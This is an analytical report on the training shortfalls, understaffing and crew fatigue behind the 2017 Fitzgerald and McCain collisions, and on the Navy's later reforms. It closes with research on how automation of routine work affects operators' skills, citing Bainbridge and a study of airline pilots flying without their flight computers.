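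A ship could keep operating with an expired certification if it filed a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The plan was supposed to describe the danger, list precautions such as taking on extra supervisors, and set a date for recertifying. Commanders ashore would then decide whether the ship should sail. The Comprehensive Review found that the plans had mostly become notices of missed training with a schedule for catching up. Nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one, and the Seventh Fleet relied on them when it assigned missions. The review team recommended canceling all existing plans until inspectors had checked the ships.

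The two destroyers lacked more certifications than most of the ships. GAO documents cited in The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) showed that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten. The Navy objected to these findings. If all 11 ships needed the same ten certifications, the 37 percent that had expired comes to about 41, and these two ships accounted for 16.

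These figures are hard to fully reconcile with the Navy's statement that both ships had passed their navigation certification. The Navy certifies navigation and seamanship separately, so a ship can have a current certification in one but not the other. But if navigation was among the ten categories, the two accounts of the Fitzgerald contradict each other.

Expired certifications are weaker evidence about the collisions than they seem, because renewing them would have put the crews through exercises that mostly ignored merchant traffic. The surface warfare certification is a partial exception, since its more advanced exercises are hard to complete unless the CIC and the bridge work together. That certification had been expired for between nine and 17 months on all four ships, and the lost training time probably mattered more than the missing certificates.

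### Officers who learned from compact disks

Surface warfare officers drive the Navy's surface ships and eventually command them. For almost three decades, new ones went to a full-time school. In 2003 the Navy closed the course and sent them straight to their ships with the lessons on a set of compact disks, which officers nicknamed "SWOS in a Box" after the Surface Warfare Officers School. The Comprehensive Review's history of the school shows how formal training shrank and grew back:

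| Period | Initial training for new officers |
|---|---|
| 1975–2003 | 16-week course, including two eight-hour sessions on small training vessels until 1993 |
| 2003–2008 | Compact disks on board, then a three-week course after about a year |
| 2008–2012 | Three-week introduction, plus the later three-week course |
| 2012–2016 | Eight-week course |
| From 2016 | Nine-week course |

GAO gives a somewhat different history, in which the old course lasted six months and classroom training returned in late 2010. It reports that the Navy said the cut saved about $50 million a year. In 2010 GAO recommended that the Navy measure how training affected officers' performance. The Navy agreed but never did, so nobody knows how much the cut reduced officers' ability.

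The cut probably affected the supervisors of 2017 more than the youngest officers. Officers become department heads after about eight years, so those who joined between 2003 and 2012 were typically department heads, or close to it, by the time of the collisions. They helped teach newcomers and judge their work. A first-tour officer in 2017 would normally have taken the eight- or nine-week course, although the McCain's conning officer hadn't.

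The restored course still left much of the training to the ships. It was too short to teach more than about half of the required fundamentals and equipment theory. Ship-driving took up 113 hours, including 32 in simulators. The Navy planned to add 11 hours on automatic radar plotting by November 2017, which was after both collisions.

Once aboard, new officers had to compete for practice. The Navy recruited more of them than its ships needed so that enough would remain to become department heads. They had 18 months to finish their surface warfare qualification, and many spent part of that time on a ship in a shipyard. The Comprehensive Review concluded that these policies pushed them to value getting qualified over gaining experience. An officer's first tour lasted two years, so many left their first ship just as they were starting to get good at driving it.

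### The sailors who run the radars

Operations specialists, the enlisted sailors who run the CIC's radars and track other ships for the bridge, had even less schooling. The review team found that their introductory course taught too little radar theory, and that there was no course for mid-level petty officers or the most senior specialists. The schools did not adequately teach them to tune a surface-search radar, and the Fitzgerald's crew could not do it.

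The Navy also had no formal course on using Aegis consoles to track surface ships. The surface warfare coordinator is the CIC position that matters most for avoiding collisions, but the specialists who stood that watch learned the consoles on board. The review team recommended creating formal training for the position by the end of March 2018.

Learning on the job can work well when the older sailors are experts, but at least one supervisor on the Fitzgerald had no useful advice about tuning the radar. The review team thought that cuts to formal schooling had contributed to a decline in knowledge across the surface fleet over many years. Individual sailors who never learned to tune a radar have not suffered skill decay, even if the Navy once had more people who could do it.

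### Testing 164 qualified officers

Before 2018, the Navy had not systematically recorded how well its officers could drive ships. From January to March that year, the Surface Warfare Officers School tested 164 qualified first-tour OODs from 61 ships. Twenty-seven completed the test with no concerns, 108 with some concerns and 29 with significant concerns, according to Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018).

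Each officer took written tests on the rules of the road and on navigation and ship handling, then stood a watch in a bridge simulator. According to Cunha and Dearth, who analyzed the results at the Naval Postgraduate School, the officer received a briefing on the weather, traffic, schedule and captain's orders, and had time to set up the radar. School staff played the conning officer and the junior officer of the deck. They wore civilian clothes so that their higher rank would not intimidate the officer giving them orders. An officer who had already commanded a ship played the captain and graded the performance.

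Many of the problems had also appeared in the collisions. The Washington Times (2018) reported that officers had trouble operating radar and applying the rules of the road, especially in low visibility. Most avoided near-collisions, but those who got into one often failed to take the immediate action needed to escape.

The school chose the officers at random and every one of them took part, so the sample should represent first-tour OODs well. If we treat it as a simple random sample, probably 12 to 23 percent of all such officers would have raised no concerns, and probably 13 to 24 percent would have raised significant concerns. The true uncertainty is a little larger, because officers from the same ship have similar training and experience.

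Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the Pacific surface force, said the results were about what the Navy had expected, with a "bell curve distribution". A bell curve only describes how scores are spread around the middle. The officer in the middle here was already allowed to take charge of a warship's bridge, yet performed in a way that worried an experienced captain.

Brown also pointed out that these were the Navy's most junior qualified officers. The Washington Times reported the next day that ships had tried to send their "most seasoned" people and the Navy had refused. This is a good reason not to apply the percentages to every OOD in the fleet. They are no less alarming for the ships these officers were driving, since the McCain's OOD was newly qualified too.

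Some merchant officers also appear to lack basic skills despite their formal credentials. The Comprehensive Review cites more than 1,600 assessments of civilian mariners at a maritime institute, where 36 percent turned left in an emergency and 35 percent could not tune their radar properly. It does not explain how the institute selected these people, so the results can't show whether Navy officers were better or worse.

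Cunha and Dearth found that officers did better in the simulator if they had spent more days on the bridge, completed more special operations or passed the written tests. Practice plausibly improved their scores, but the study can't prove it, because captains may give their best officers more chances to drive. The study also relied on officers' own reports of their experience, which the survey recorded in broad categories.

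The study provides little evidence about skill decay. The time since an officer's last course in bridge teamwork made no significant difference to the score, but the data on recent practice were limited. Cunha and Dearth suggest, based partly on research on pilots, that more practice may slow the loss of skills. The Navy would have to assess the same OODs more than once to test this.

### More training and ten checks

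The Navy's largest reform was to lengthen officers' training. Before the collisions, officers needed 174 hours of ship-driving instruction in the courses around their first assignment. The Navy raised this to 203 hours by January 2019. In June 2019 it added a four-week course of 158 hours, and it planned to reach 535 hours in 2021. The plans included new simulator centers in San Diego and Norfolk, and the Navy expected to spend about $467 million through fiscal year 2025.

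The Navy modeled the program on training for the Littoral Combat Ship, a smaller warship whose officers do much of their practice in simulators because crews take turns aboard. The Navy says those officers have often outperformed others at sea and in assessments. One of these ships, the USS Billings, hit a merchant ship while leaving a pier in Montreal in June 2019, but a single accident is weak evidence about a whole training program.

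The Navy also introduced ten checks of officers' ship-driving skills over their careers, as the review team had recommended. Seven were in place by August 2019, and an early version of another was in use in 2018. Some of the checks have consequences for officers who fail them. Department heads could previously retake a ship-handling test for command as often as they needed. In 2018 the school limited them to three attempts, and five of the 256 it assessed lost the chance to advance.

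Since September 2018, officers have had to record their ship-driving experience in a logbook. Captains can use it to tell an officer with hundreds of hours on the bridge from one who has only met the minimum. The entries are handwritten, which makes them harder to compare across the fleet.

The review team also recommended simulators that included the CIC, and exercises in heavy traffic that bridge and CIC teams would have to complete together, with the captain present. It called for a policy by the end of November 2017 on requalifying sailors who move temporarily to another ship or whose equipment changes. These proposals address the Fitzgerald's silent CIC and the McCain's borrowed sailors more directly than longer courses for officers do. The new centers' main courses, as GAO described them in 2019, were for individual officers.

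Differences between ships remained a concern. In its lesson on the McCain, Naval Safety Command warns that training on one version of a system may not prepare a sailor to operate another safely. The warning dates from 2021 or later, because it compares the differences to those between Windows 10 and Windows 11, which was released in 2021.

### Whether the reforms worked

In 2019 GAO found that the Navy had no good way to tell whether the new training worked. GAO's *Navy Readiness* notes that the Navy had no plan to survey opinion across the fleet or to test ship-driving skills routinely. The 2018 check was the obvious baseline, but the Navy did not plan to keep repeating it. It also had no plan for analyzing the logbooks. Captains still had no common standard for approving an OOD, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy lacks means to evaluate success of revamped ship-driving training*. Navy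 officials defended this by saying that captains know their own ships' operating conditions.

That argument is reasonable up to a point, since a captain knows more than a distant office about which waters the ship will cross and whom to trust there. But the McCain's captain had approved a sailor the day the sailor came aboard. A common minimum standard would still leave captains free to demand more.

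GAO also talked to about 225 officers on 12 ships. Many liked the simulators and practical exercises, but in 19 of 24 group discussions, officers described trouble applying what they had learned, for example because the course differed from their duties or because months passed before they could use the training. Some senior officers said they still had to teach newcomers how to drive in heavy traffic. The ships were not a representative sample, and the interviews ended before the new four-week course began.

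The Navy agreed to all of GAO's recommendations. Its senior officials said it could take 16 years or more to know whether the changes had produced better captains. By that estimate, the Navy will have to wait until about 2035 to judge the officers who took the first four-week course in 2019. Repeating the 2018 check on new first-tour officers would give an earlier but narrower result.

GAO's *Navy Readiness* (June 2021) found that the Navy had made only minor changes to surface warfare officers' careers, such as longer training and tours. Ships still had more trainees than positions, although the Comprehensive Review had advised matching the two. The Maritime Executive cites the destroyer USS Mustin, which had 18 trainees for six positions in 2020. At that ratio, each trainee gets about a third of the practice they would get with one trainee per position.

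The Navy takes on too many trainees partly because so many officers leave. Stars and Stripes' *Navy is struggling to retain surface warfare officers, watchdog report finds* (2021) cites GAO's finding that 33 percent of surface warfare officers stay, compared with 45 percent of officers in similar Navy jobs. Among female surface warfare officers, 12 percent stay. If more officers stayed, the Navy could recruit fewer and give each one more time driving the ship.

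Specialization is another way to increase practice. The Navy trains its surface officers to work in every department, so they spend less time on the bridge while they learn engineering or weapons. Officers told GAO by four to one that specialized careers would prepare them better. The argument for the existing system is that a captain has to oversee all the departments and make decisions that affect several at once. GAO recommended that the Navy regularly compare its career path with the alternatives, which it had not done in more than a century, but did not tell it to abandon the existing one.

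## Crew size, working hours and fatigue

A crew too small for its ship's daily work struggles to find extra time for practice. In 2001 the Navy began cutting the crews of its surface ships to save money, partly by having technology do work that sailors had done. It called the policy optimal manning. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the smaller crews had harmed readiness and began to enlarge them. Seven years later, the Fitzgerald still had too few sailors, and the watch teams on both destroyers were short of sleep.

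### A bridge designed for three people

Between 2001 and 2004, the US Navy changed its long-standing watch practices so that ships could operate with fewer people. It modeled the change on merchant ships, where two to four people run the bridge. According to its Comprehensive Review, the Navy added commercial navigation tools and other automation piece by piece through "smart ship" programs.

From 2003 to 2005, it also sought money to develop a destroyer bridge for a team of three. The junior officer of the deck would steer and keep a lookout from near the front. The OOD would supervise and read the radar, AIS and electronic charts on nearby consoles, with little help from the CIC.

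The Navy reduced crews long before it had the integrated bridge that was supposed to make up for the reductions. It delivered the first truly integrated bridge in 2011, a year after it had begun to restore crews. For about ten years, therefore, many ships had smaller crews without the equipment meant to compensate. Automation can harm a crew even if it never erodes anyone's skill, because planners may cut positions before the technology works.

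When the Navy returned to its older crewing practices in 2013, it did not tell ships how to reorganize their watches. The Review found that the Navy had never re-examined which watch stations a ship needs to keep track of other vessels. Navy orders described the positions but not when to fill them, so captains mostly copied the teams they had inherited or seen on previous ships. Nobody the reviewers interviewed could name a guide to using the installed equipment together.

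The McCain had the same mismatch. The documents and training for its new steering system were still designed for an optimally manned ship, but fifteen people were on the bridge when it collided. More people do not help much if nobody has worked out what each should watch. The Review recommended that the Navy define the bridge and CIC stations for all conditions by the end of March 2018, and make the surface warfare coordinator the main person in the CIC responsible for avoiding other ships.

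### How the Navy calculated its crews

The Navy sets the size of a crew by estimating the ship's work and dividing it among sailors who each work a standard week. In simplified form:

$$\text{sailors required} = \frac{\text{hours of work per week}}{\text{working hours per sailor per week}}$$

The calculated crew size depends heavily on how many hours each sailor is assumed to work. If planners raise that number by 5 percent, the calculated crew shrinks by almost 5 percent, although the ship has just as much work as before.

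GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) examined the assumptions behind the crew cuts on cruisers and destroyers and recommended that the Navy reassess them. At about the same time, a panel under retired Vice Admiral Phillip Balisle reviewed the condition of the surface fleet and concluded that optimal manning, a longer standard work week and shorter courses for new officers had all directly contributed to the decline in readiness.

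The Balisle panel found that ships were permanently short 8.4 percent of their crews, and recommended assigning optimally manned ships 110 percent of their authorized crews. With the same shortfall, those ships would have had about 101 percent of their authorized crews aboard. But the panel did not accept every complaint about workload. It noticed that the needs crews reported did not match the working day it observed, and suggested that crews could change their routines to get more maintenance done.

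The Navy restored about 2,200 positions in its budget plan for fiscal year 2012, including 1,313 on destroyers. However, the number of unfilled positions at sea rose from 1,546 in March 2016 to 6,592 in March 2017, as a large group of recruits from 2013 finished their time at sea. The Navy did not expect the numbers to improve until 2019. Its personnel managers reported that most specialties were fully manned, but about 15 percent of sailors were typically unavailable for medical, legal or similar reasons, and the gaps were mainly on ships.

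In May 2017, a month before the Fitzgerald's collision, GAO recommended that the Navy reassess the standard work week and count the work crews do in port. The Navy replied that it had adjusted the work week about two years earlier and had begun studying work in port. By October, it had finished reviewing one of the seven versions of its destroyer, and the first results indicated that the ships needed more enlisted sailors.

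Surveys of working hours support this. The Navy assumed a 13-hour day for sailors on operational ships, but they spent 29 percent more time than planned on watch, 58 percent more on training and drills, and 64 percent more on inspections, assemblies and similar interruptions. Sailors made up the time by resting less. They slept 28 percent less than the plan allowed, or about five and three-quarter hours a night if the plan allowed eight.

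### Empty positions on the Fitzgerald

The Fitzgerald had about 270 people on board, short of the 303 the Navy called for, according to a ProPublica account quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *FITZGERALD and the Wages of Making it Happen*. Nearly 40 percent of the crew had changed during eight months in the repair yard, leaving the ship with the highest share of newcomers of any destroyer in the fleet.

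Some of the missing people had skills the Fitzgerald badly needed. The technician in charge of its radar was on medical leave, and the Navy had sent no replacement. The ship also had no senior quartermaster to train inexperienced sailors to steer. ProPublica reported that the post had been empty for more than two years. The ship's squadron wrote, in a request quoted in Rear Admiral Fort's report, that no active-duty sailor of the right rank had filled it for more than three years.

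Military Times' *Lack of a senior quartermaster contributed to Fitz disaster* (2019) adds that one sailor had been due to stay until September 2017 but was ordered to leave active duty a year early. The ship had a quartermaster qualified as assistant navigator, but Fort judged that sailor's knowledge "poor". The number of quartermasters aboard would therefore have understated the problem, because the ship needed someone who could teach navigation.

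The shortage also made it difficult to post lookouts on both sides, as the Navy had once commonly done. This explains why the crew covered only one side, but not why they chose port. If the crew could spare only one lookout, they should have posted that person to starboard, at least once the OOD had noticed the container ships there.

The Navy often filled shortages on one ship by creating them on another. From 1 May 2017, it temporarily sent 49 sailors with needed skills from ships under repair to others leaving Japan. Without them, many of those ships could not have met the requirements to deploy. But the borrowed sailors lost time for courses and rest, and the shipmates they left behind had to do their work.

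A lack of people is a weaker explanation for the McCain's collision. The destroyer had a crew of 280, according to the NTSB. There were plenty of people on the bridge, but they lacked the right knowledge and enough sleep.

### The Fitzgerald's last day

The Fitzgerald had been home for only ten days when it left Yokosuka on 16 June. It had returned from its previous patrol after a mistake by the crew caused a fire and a temporary loss of all power, Navy Times reported, and it went back to sea without the usual maintenance period. The US Navy's timeline shows how much work the crew then did in one day:

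| Time | What the crew was doing |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Shore leave ended for everyone |
| 09:00 | Navigation briefing |
| 10:30 | Sea and anchor detail took its stations to leave port |
| 11:30 | Left the pier |
| 12:10 | Anchored to load ammunition |
| 15:45 | Sea and anchor detail took its stations again |
| 16:24 | Got under way |
| 17:36 to 21:11 | Helicopter landing practice and certification |
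| 21:16 | Modified navigation detail took its stations for a boat trip to put trainers ashore |
| By 22:00 | The watch team of the collision was on duty |
| About 23:00 | Boat trip finished, and the ship headed out to sea |
| 01:30:34 | Collision |

The collision came 19 and a half hours after shore leave ended. Without a nap, a sailor who got up at 05:00 to be on board by 06:00 would have been awake for 17 hours when the watch began and more than 20 at the collision. The timeline does not record who slept during the day, but the busy schedule left few obvious chances to sleep, and the boat was still running an hour into the watch.

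Many of the watchstanders probably also started the day tired. The Washington Times (2021) reported that GAO had found that people on bridge watch on both destroyers had slept little or not at all the night before. In a survey of the Fitzgerald's crew earlier in 2017, one sailor wrote, "Your people are exhausted mentally and physically." Military Times' *A warship doomed by confusion, indecision and ultimately panic on the bridge* (2019) reported that the bridge team also felt exhausted on the night of the collision.

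The Navy, in its public report, blamed the ship's leaders for allowing this schedule and failing to plan for rest. The NTSB also blamed higher levels of the Navy, listing their poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue as a contributing factor. The NTSB's finding is fairer to the captain, who could have spread out some of the day's work but did not control how soon the ship returned to sea. Surveys on 21 of the 22 Navy ships based in Japan also showed signs of exhaustion, high stress or lack of sleep.

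### An hour of rest on the McCain

The McCain did not use fixed watch hours that suited the body clock, and witnesses told investigators that fatigue, even exhaustion, was hurting morale. The captain went to the bridge at 01:15 on 21 August and stayed there until after the collision, more than four hours later.

Fatigue was one reason the John S. McCain's commanding officer put off setting the sea and anchor detail until 06:00, an hour after the ship was due to enter the strait's traffic lanes. He wanted to give the crew more rest and reduce the chance that someone would fall overboard in the dark, and he planned to be on the bridge himself as a precaution.

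His reasons were sensible, but the delay gave the resting sailors only about an extra hour, and it meant the ship entered one of the world's busiest waterways without its most qualified helmsmen at the controls. His presence did not make up for their absence, because he misunderstood how to recover the steering and was probably tired too. If the crew needed more sleep, it would have been safer to set the detail on time and let people rest in port, or to arrive later.

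Meal breaks made the handover of the controls harder, because several watchstanders were relieving one another to eat when the captain ordered the throttles moved to the lee helm. Radar operators on the cruiser Lake Champlain had also changed over for a meal shortly before it hit the fishing boat, although the ship used a watch schedule fitted to the body clock. Meals and other work can undermine a good watch schedule if they interrupt it at the wrong time.

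### How lost sleep affects a watch

Sleepiness depends mainly on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day. The body clock makes people sleepiest in the hours before dawn. The Fitzgerald collided at 01:30, after a very long day, and the McCain at 05:24, close to the time when people are sleepiest.

A tired person can respond normally for minutes and then miss something obvious. Such lapses are especially likely when someone has to watch a screen on which little happens, as in much of the work in a CIC. Tired people also find it harder to revise a plan when the situation changes, and they often misjudge how impaired they are. The US Navy's review team found that sailors put too much faith in motivation and caffeine.

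The team cited research in which performance fell by as much as 30 percent after one night without sleep, and by up to 60 percent on a second night when people also had to do mental work continuously. Those figures are for severe sleep loss and are of little use for estimating how often a tired radar operator will miss a ship. GAO reported that the Navy's data also showed sailors becoming less effective after long periods without sleep.

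Watch schedules can make fatigue worse. The Navy's most common rotation was five hours on watch and ten off, which sailors called "five and dimes". A sailor whose first watch starts at 22:00 starts the next three at 13:00, 04:00 and 19:00, and doesn't start at 22:00 again for five days. Nita Shattuck, a sleep researcher quoted in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Navy's Use of Sleep-Optimized Watchbill Continues to Rise*, said that people cannot adapt to this 15-hour cycle.

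A schedule that fits the body clock repeats every 24 hours, so each sailor works and sleeps at about the same times each day. The number of groups sharing the watch, which the Navy calls sections, determines how long each sailor spends on it:

| Hours on and off | Sections needed | Average hours on watch per day | Same times each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on, 10 off | 3 | 8 | No |
| 4 on, 8 off | 3 | 8 | Yes |
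| 3 on, 9 off | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 on, 18 off | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 12 on, 12 off | 2 | 12 | Yes |

Replacing five and dimes with four hours on and eight off needs no extra people. But a sailor can get eight hours of unbroken sleep only by going straight to bed after a watch and straight back to work after waking. A fourth section cuts each sailor's time on watch by two hours a day and leaves longer breaks, but it needs a third more qualified watchstanders, so a shortage of people can limit how much the crew sleeps. The review team also warned that twelve on and twelve off leaves too little time for sleep, because sailors have other work to do after their watch.

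### Which mistakes fatigue explains

The Comprehensive Review classed fatigue as a contributing factor in both collisions, which by its definition means that better rest might have prevented them. This judgment applies to each accident as a whole. To show that fatigue caused a particular mistake, investigators would need to know how well the same person did the same task when rested, and the Navy had few such measurements.

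Fatigue is a poor explanation for the gaps in the watch teams' knowledge. The Fitzgerald's operators had never learned to tune a radar, and the McCain's helmsman had never learned what the emergency override button did. The McCain's captain and several others shared the helmsman's mistaken belief about the button, which suggests a gap in training more than a lapse by one tired sailor.

Fatigue cannot fully explain the Fitzgerald's bad habits. Watchstanders told Fort that they had often seen badly tuned radars, so the problem predated that day's schedule. The Lake Champlain's crew made similar mistakes in communication and radar work shortly before noon. Although the Fitzgerald's two teams stopped talking at the start of their watch, fatigue may still have contributed, because most of them had probably been up since early morning.

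Fatigue more convincingly explains slow reactions in the last few minutes. After the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck changed her mind about which way to turn, the conning officer "froze", and then both of them shouted orders to the helm. Lack of sleep could have made this worse, but the conning officer might have frozen even if rested, since crews had little practice at emergencies.

The McCain's lee helmsman, whom the NTSB singled out as especially fatigued, twice slowed only one propeller shaft. He and the officers around him might have noticed the mismatch sooner if they had slept, though the touch screen made it hard to see. The evidence supports fatigue as one cause among several but doesn't show how much of the delay it caused.

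Fatigue may also have kept capable people off watch. The McCain's best helmsmen were off watch because of a decision to let them sleep. On the Fitzgerald, the captain, executive officer and navigator left the bridge around 23:00, after the same long day as everyone else. Nobody has shown that they left because they were tired, but a less crowded schedule would have made it easier for one of them to stay through the heavy traffic.

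Fatigue makes it harder to judge whether the watch teams had lost skill. A tired expert and a rested novice can make the same mistake, so an error made after 20 hours awake is weak evidence of what that person could do when rested.

### Sleep policy since the collisions

Some Navy crews had tried better schedules before the service required them. John Cordle, then captain of the cruiser USS San Jacinto, worked with Shattuck's team during a seven-month deployment. They combined a 24-hour watch rotation with protected time for sleep and changes to the daily routine. The Comprehensive Review called for similar changes across the surface fleet by the end of November 2017, including limits on how long crews could work before they should no longer carry out certain tasks.

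The Navy issued a fatigue policy in 2017. Naval Safety Command's later lesson on the McCain, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, describes the policy's use of protected sleep and watch rotations based on the body clock. But GAO found in 2021 that ships had applied the policy inconsistently.

GAO surveyed officers in 2020 about their most recent deployment and estimated that 14 percent had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day, while 67 percent had slept five hours or less. More than 80 percent of respondents said that fatigue hurt work on their ships. Sailors in a separate Navy survey named workload, required meetings and drills as the main obstacles to sleep, and a new watch rotation does little to reduce these.

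The survey showed that most officers were still getting far too little sleep three years after the Navy had identified the problem. It did not show whether the policy had helped, because there was no matching survey from before 2017 and officers were recalling their own sleep, which people often misjudge.

### Crews after 2017

The same GAO investigation found that the Navy had been understating its shortages. According to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021), the Navy had long compared crew sizes with the number of positions it funded instead of the number of people its own studies showed a ship needed. Suppose a destroyer needs 303 people and the Navy funds only 280 positions. With 270 people on board, the ship looks 96 percent full but has only 89 percent of the people it needs.

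The Navy told Military Times' *Watchdog* (2023) that by October 2023 its surface ships had an average of 14 more sailors each than in the summer of 2017. That is an improvement, but the Fitzgerald had been 33 people short. The average also does not show whether the new sailors had the skills that ships lacked.

In a 2024 audit of crewing data, GAO recommended that the Navy stop using rules that let junior sailors count as filling more senior positions. Under such rules, a ship could look fully crewed even if, like the Fitzgerald, it had no experienced quartermaster. The audit covered data only through fiscal year 2023, so it does not show how many positions are empty in 2026.

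A 2024 GAO follow-up found that the Navy had completed four of the eight recommendations from 2021. The Navy now required ships to collect fatigue data, reported crew sizes against the number of positions each ship needed, and set crewing targets based on risk. Many ships were still understaffed. According to HSToday, GAO's other remaining concerns included a lack of money to expand fatigue data collection and the Navy's failure to fix problems with sailors' mattresses.

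The armed forces have done plenty of research on fatigue, but with little coordination. GAO's *Lack of Sleep Has Left Our Military Less Combat Ready* counted 130 fatigue-related projects across the services from 2017 to 2023, of which 48 used the same wearable devices to track sleep. In early June 2026, more than 130 specialists attended the military's first Sleep and Fatigue Summit. Cordle, in *Toward a Navy Fatigue Management Program*, sees the summit as a sign that the Navy may finally be making progress. To judge whether it is, the Navy would need to repeat GAO's survey and compare the answers with each ship's watch schedule and number of qualified people on board.

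## What experiments show about skill when routine work is automated

Long hours and understaffing left the Navy's sailors little time to practice. Automation can also take practice away, even from a rested, fully staffed crew, because people don't practice work that a machine does for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them the rare, difficult cases that demand the most skill.

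### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and awareness of what it is doing now, all of which automation can weaken.

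An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. The fine timing this requires fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may overshoot like a beginner. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections.

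Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

Operators need time to build a picture of the current state of a process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took over. Someone who has to respond suddenly to a failure doesn't have that time. Because the machine has failed, the situation is also probably unusual and calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

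Each step in this argument needs its own evidence:

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People practice less once a machine does the routine work | Records of how often they do the task by hand |
| Less practice makes them worse at it | Repeated tests of their unaided work, compared with people who kept working by hand |
| Newcomers never become as good | Tests of people who trained with and without the automation |
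| People watching a reliable machine miss its failures | Hidden faults in a simulator |
| The loss matters in an emergency | Tests of rare, difficult cases |

The claim about lost practice is the hardest to test, because it takes two groups and two measurements:

$$\text{effect of automation} = (A_2 - A_1) - (M_2 - M_1)$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are people's unaided scores before and after a period of using the automation, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the scores at the same two times for people who kept working by hand. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that would have changed scores anyway, such as an easier second test. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should start out about equal, so comparing $A_2$ with $M_2$ is enough.

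### Four effects that look alike

A sailor may fail to notice that another ship is on a collision course for several reasons. The sailor may have forgotten how to plot the ship by hand (skill decay), or may have trained only with automatic tracking and never learned. The sailor may also know how to plot but have stopped watching the screen (inattention), or may believe that automatic tracking is on when it is off (mode confusion). The 2017 crews may be examples of more than one of these problems.

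Lost skill and inattention need different remedies. A refresher course can restore a lost skill, but it will not keep a skilled person attentive to a dull screen. Medical researchers call failing to learn a skill in the first place "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from deskilling, the medical term for skill decay, and from "mis-skilling", in which people learn something wrong by accepting a machine's errors.

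People can become inattentive without losing any skill. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people's attention slips within about half an hour when they watch a source on which little happens.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite navigation receiver switched, without the officers realizing it, to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed alone. According to the investigation quoted in Professional Mariner's *Even in a digital age, nav skills and judgment matter*, the officers were passively monitoring the system and missed many chances to notice the mode or the ship's drift off course. Even excellent navigators with a chart and compass could have made that mistake.

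### Airline pilots without their computers

In one of the best-known tests of skill under automation, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, and then by hand without it.

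The 16 pilots flew by hand fairly well. While approaching the airport area, they missed 5 of 96 speed and altitude targets on autopilot, 16 by hand with the guidance display, and 12 by hand without it, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They had more trouble in the hurried minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practiced flying with neither the autopilot nor the guidance display.

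The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route, and had the pilots navigate with older radio beacons. Almost all of them could still operate the beacon equipment, but four failed to set the final approach course printed on their charts, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

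The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced faults. When the airspeed readings became false, every pilot noticed something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 still flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half set it off four or more times. When one altimeter lagged, 12 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, although working altimeters were in view.

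Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when they had the navigation computer and 5 percent of the time without it. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they follow along while the computer works. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the true correlation could easily be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Pilots who were weaker navigators to begin with may also have been more inclined to let their minds wander.

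The study measured only $A_2$ in the formula. The pilots remembered thorough training in navigation, so they had probably learned it, but nobody had tested them on the same tasks years earlier. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft. False airspeed readings might confuse even pilots who fly by hand every day, especially since the copilot in this experiment had been told not to help diagnose faults.

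An older experiment did measure pilots' skills at the start. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying and tested them again after four months. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were. This decline followed a complete break from flying, not years of flying with computers. Both experiments support Bainbridge's worry about knowledge more than her worry about manual skill, since the later study found manual skills only somewhat rusty.

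### Officers and sailors with electronic aids

Research on ships has found good evidence that automation changes what people do and notice, but much less evidence about whether they lose skills. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* draws on interviews with navigators on two ships, who described moving from "hands-on" work to a "backup" role. On one ship, the 1,400-ton Korsvika, the automatic system could dock even in zero visibility, and navigators got no practice at docking when it did.

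The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board reported the views of officers whose electronic charts were combined with radar and AIS, nearly all of whom saw automatic radar plotting as their primary tool for avoiding other ships. Researchers would have to switch off the automatic plotting and have the officers use a maneuvering board to find out whether they could still avoid collisions without it.

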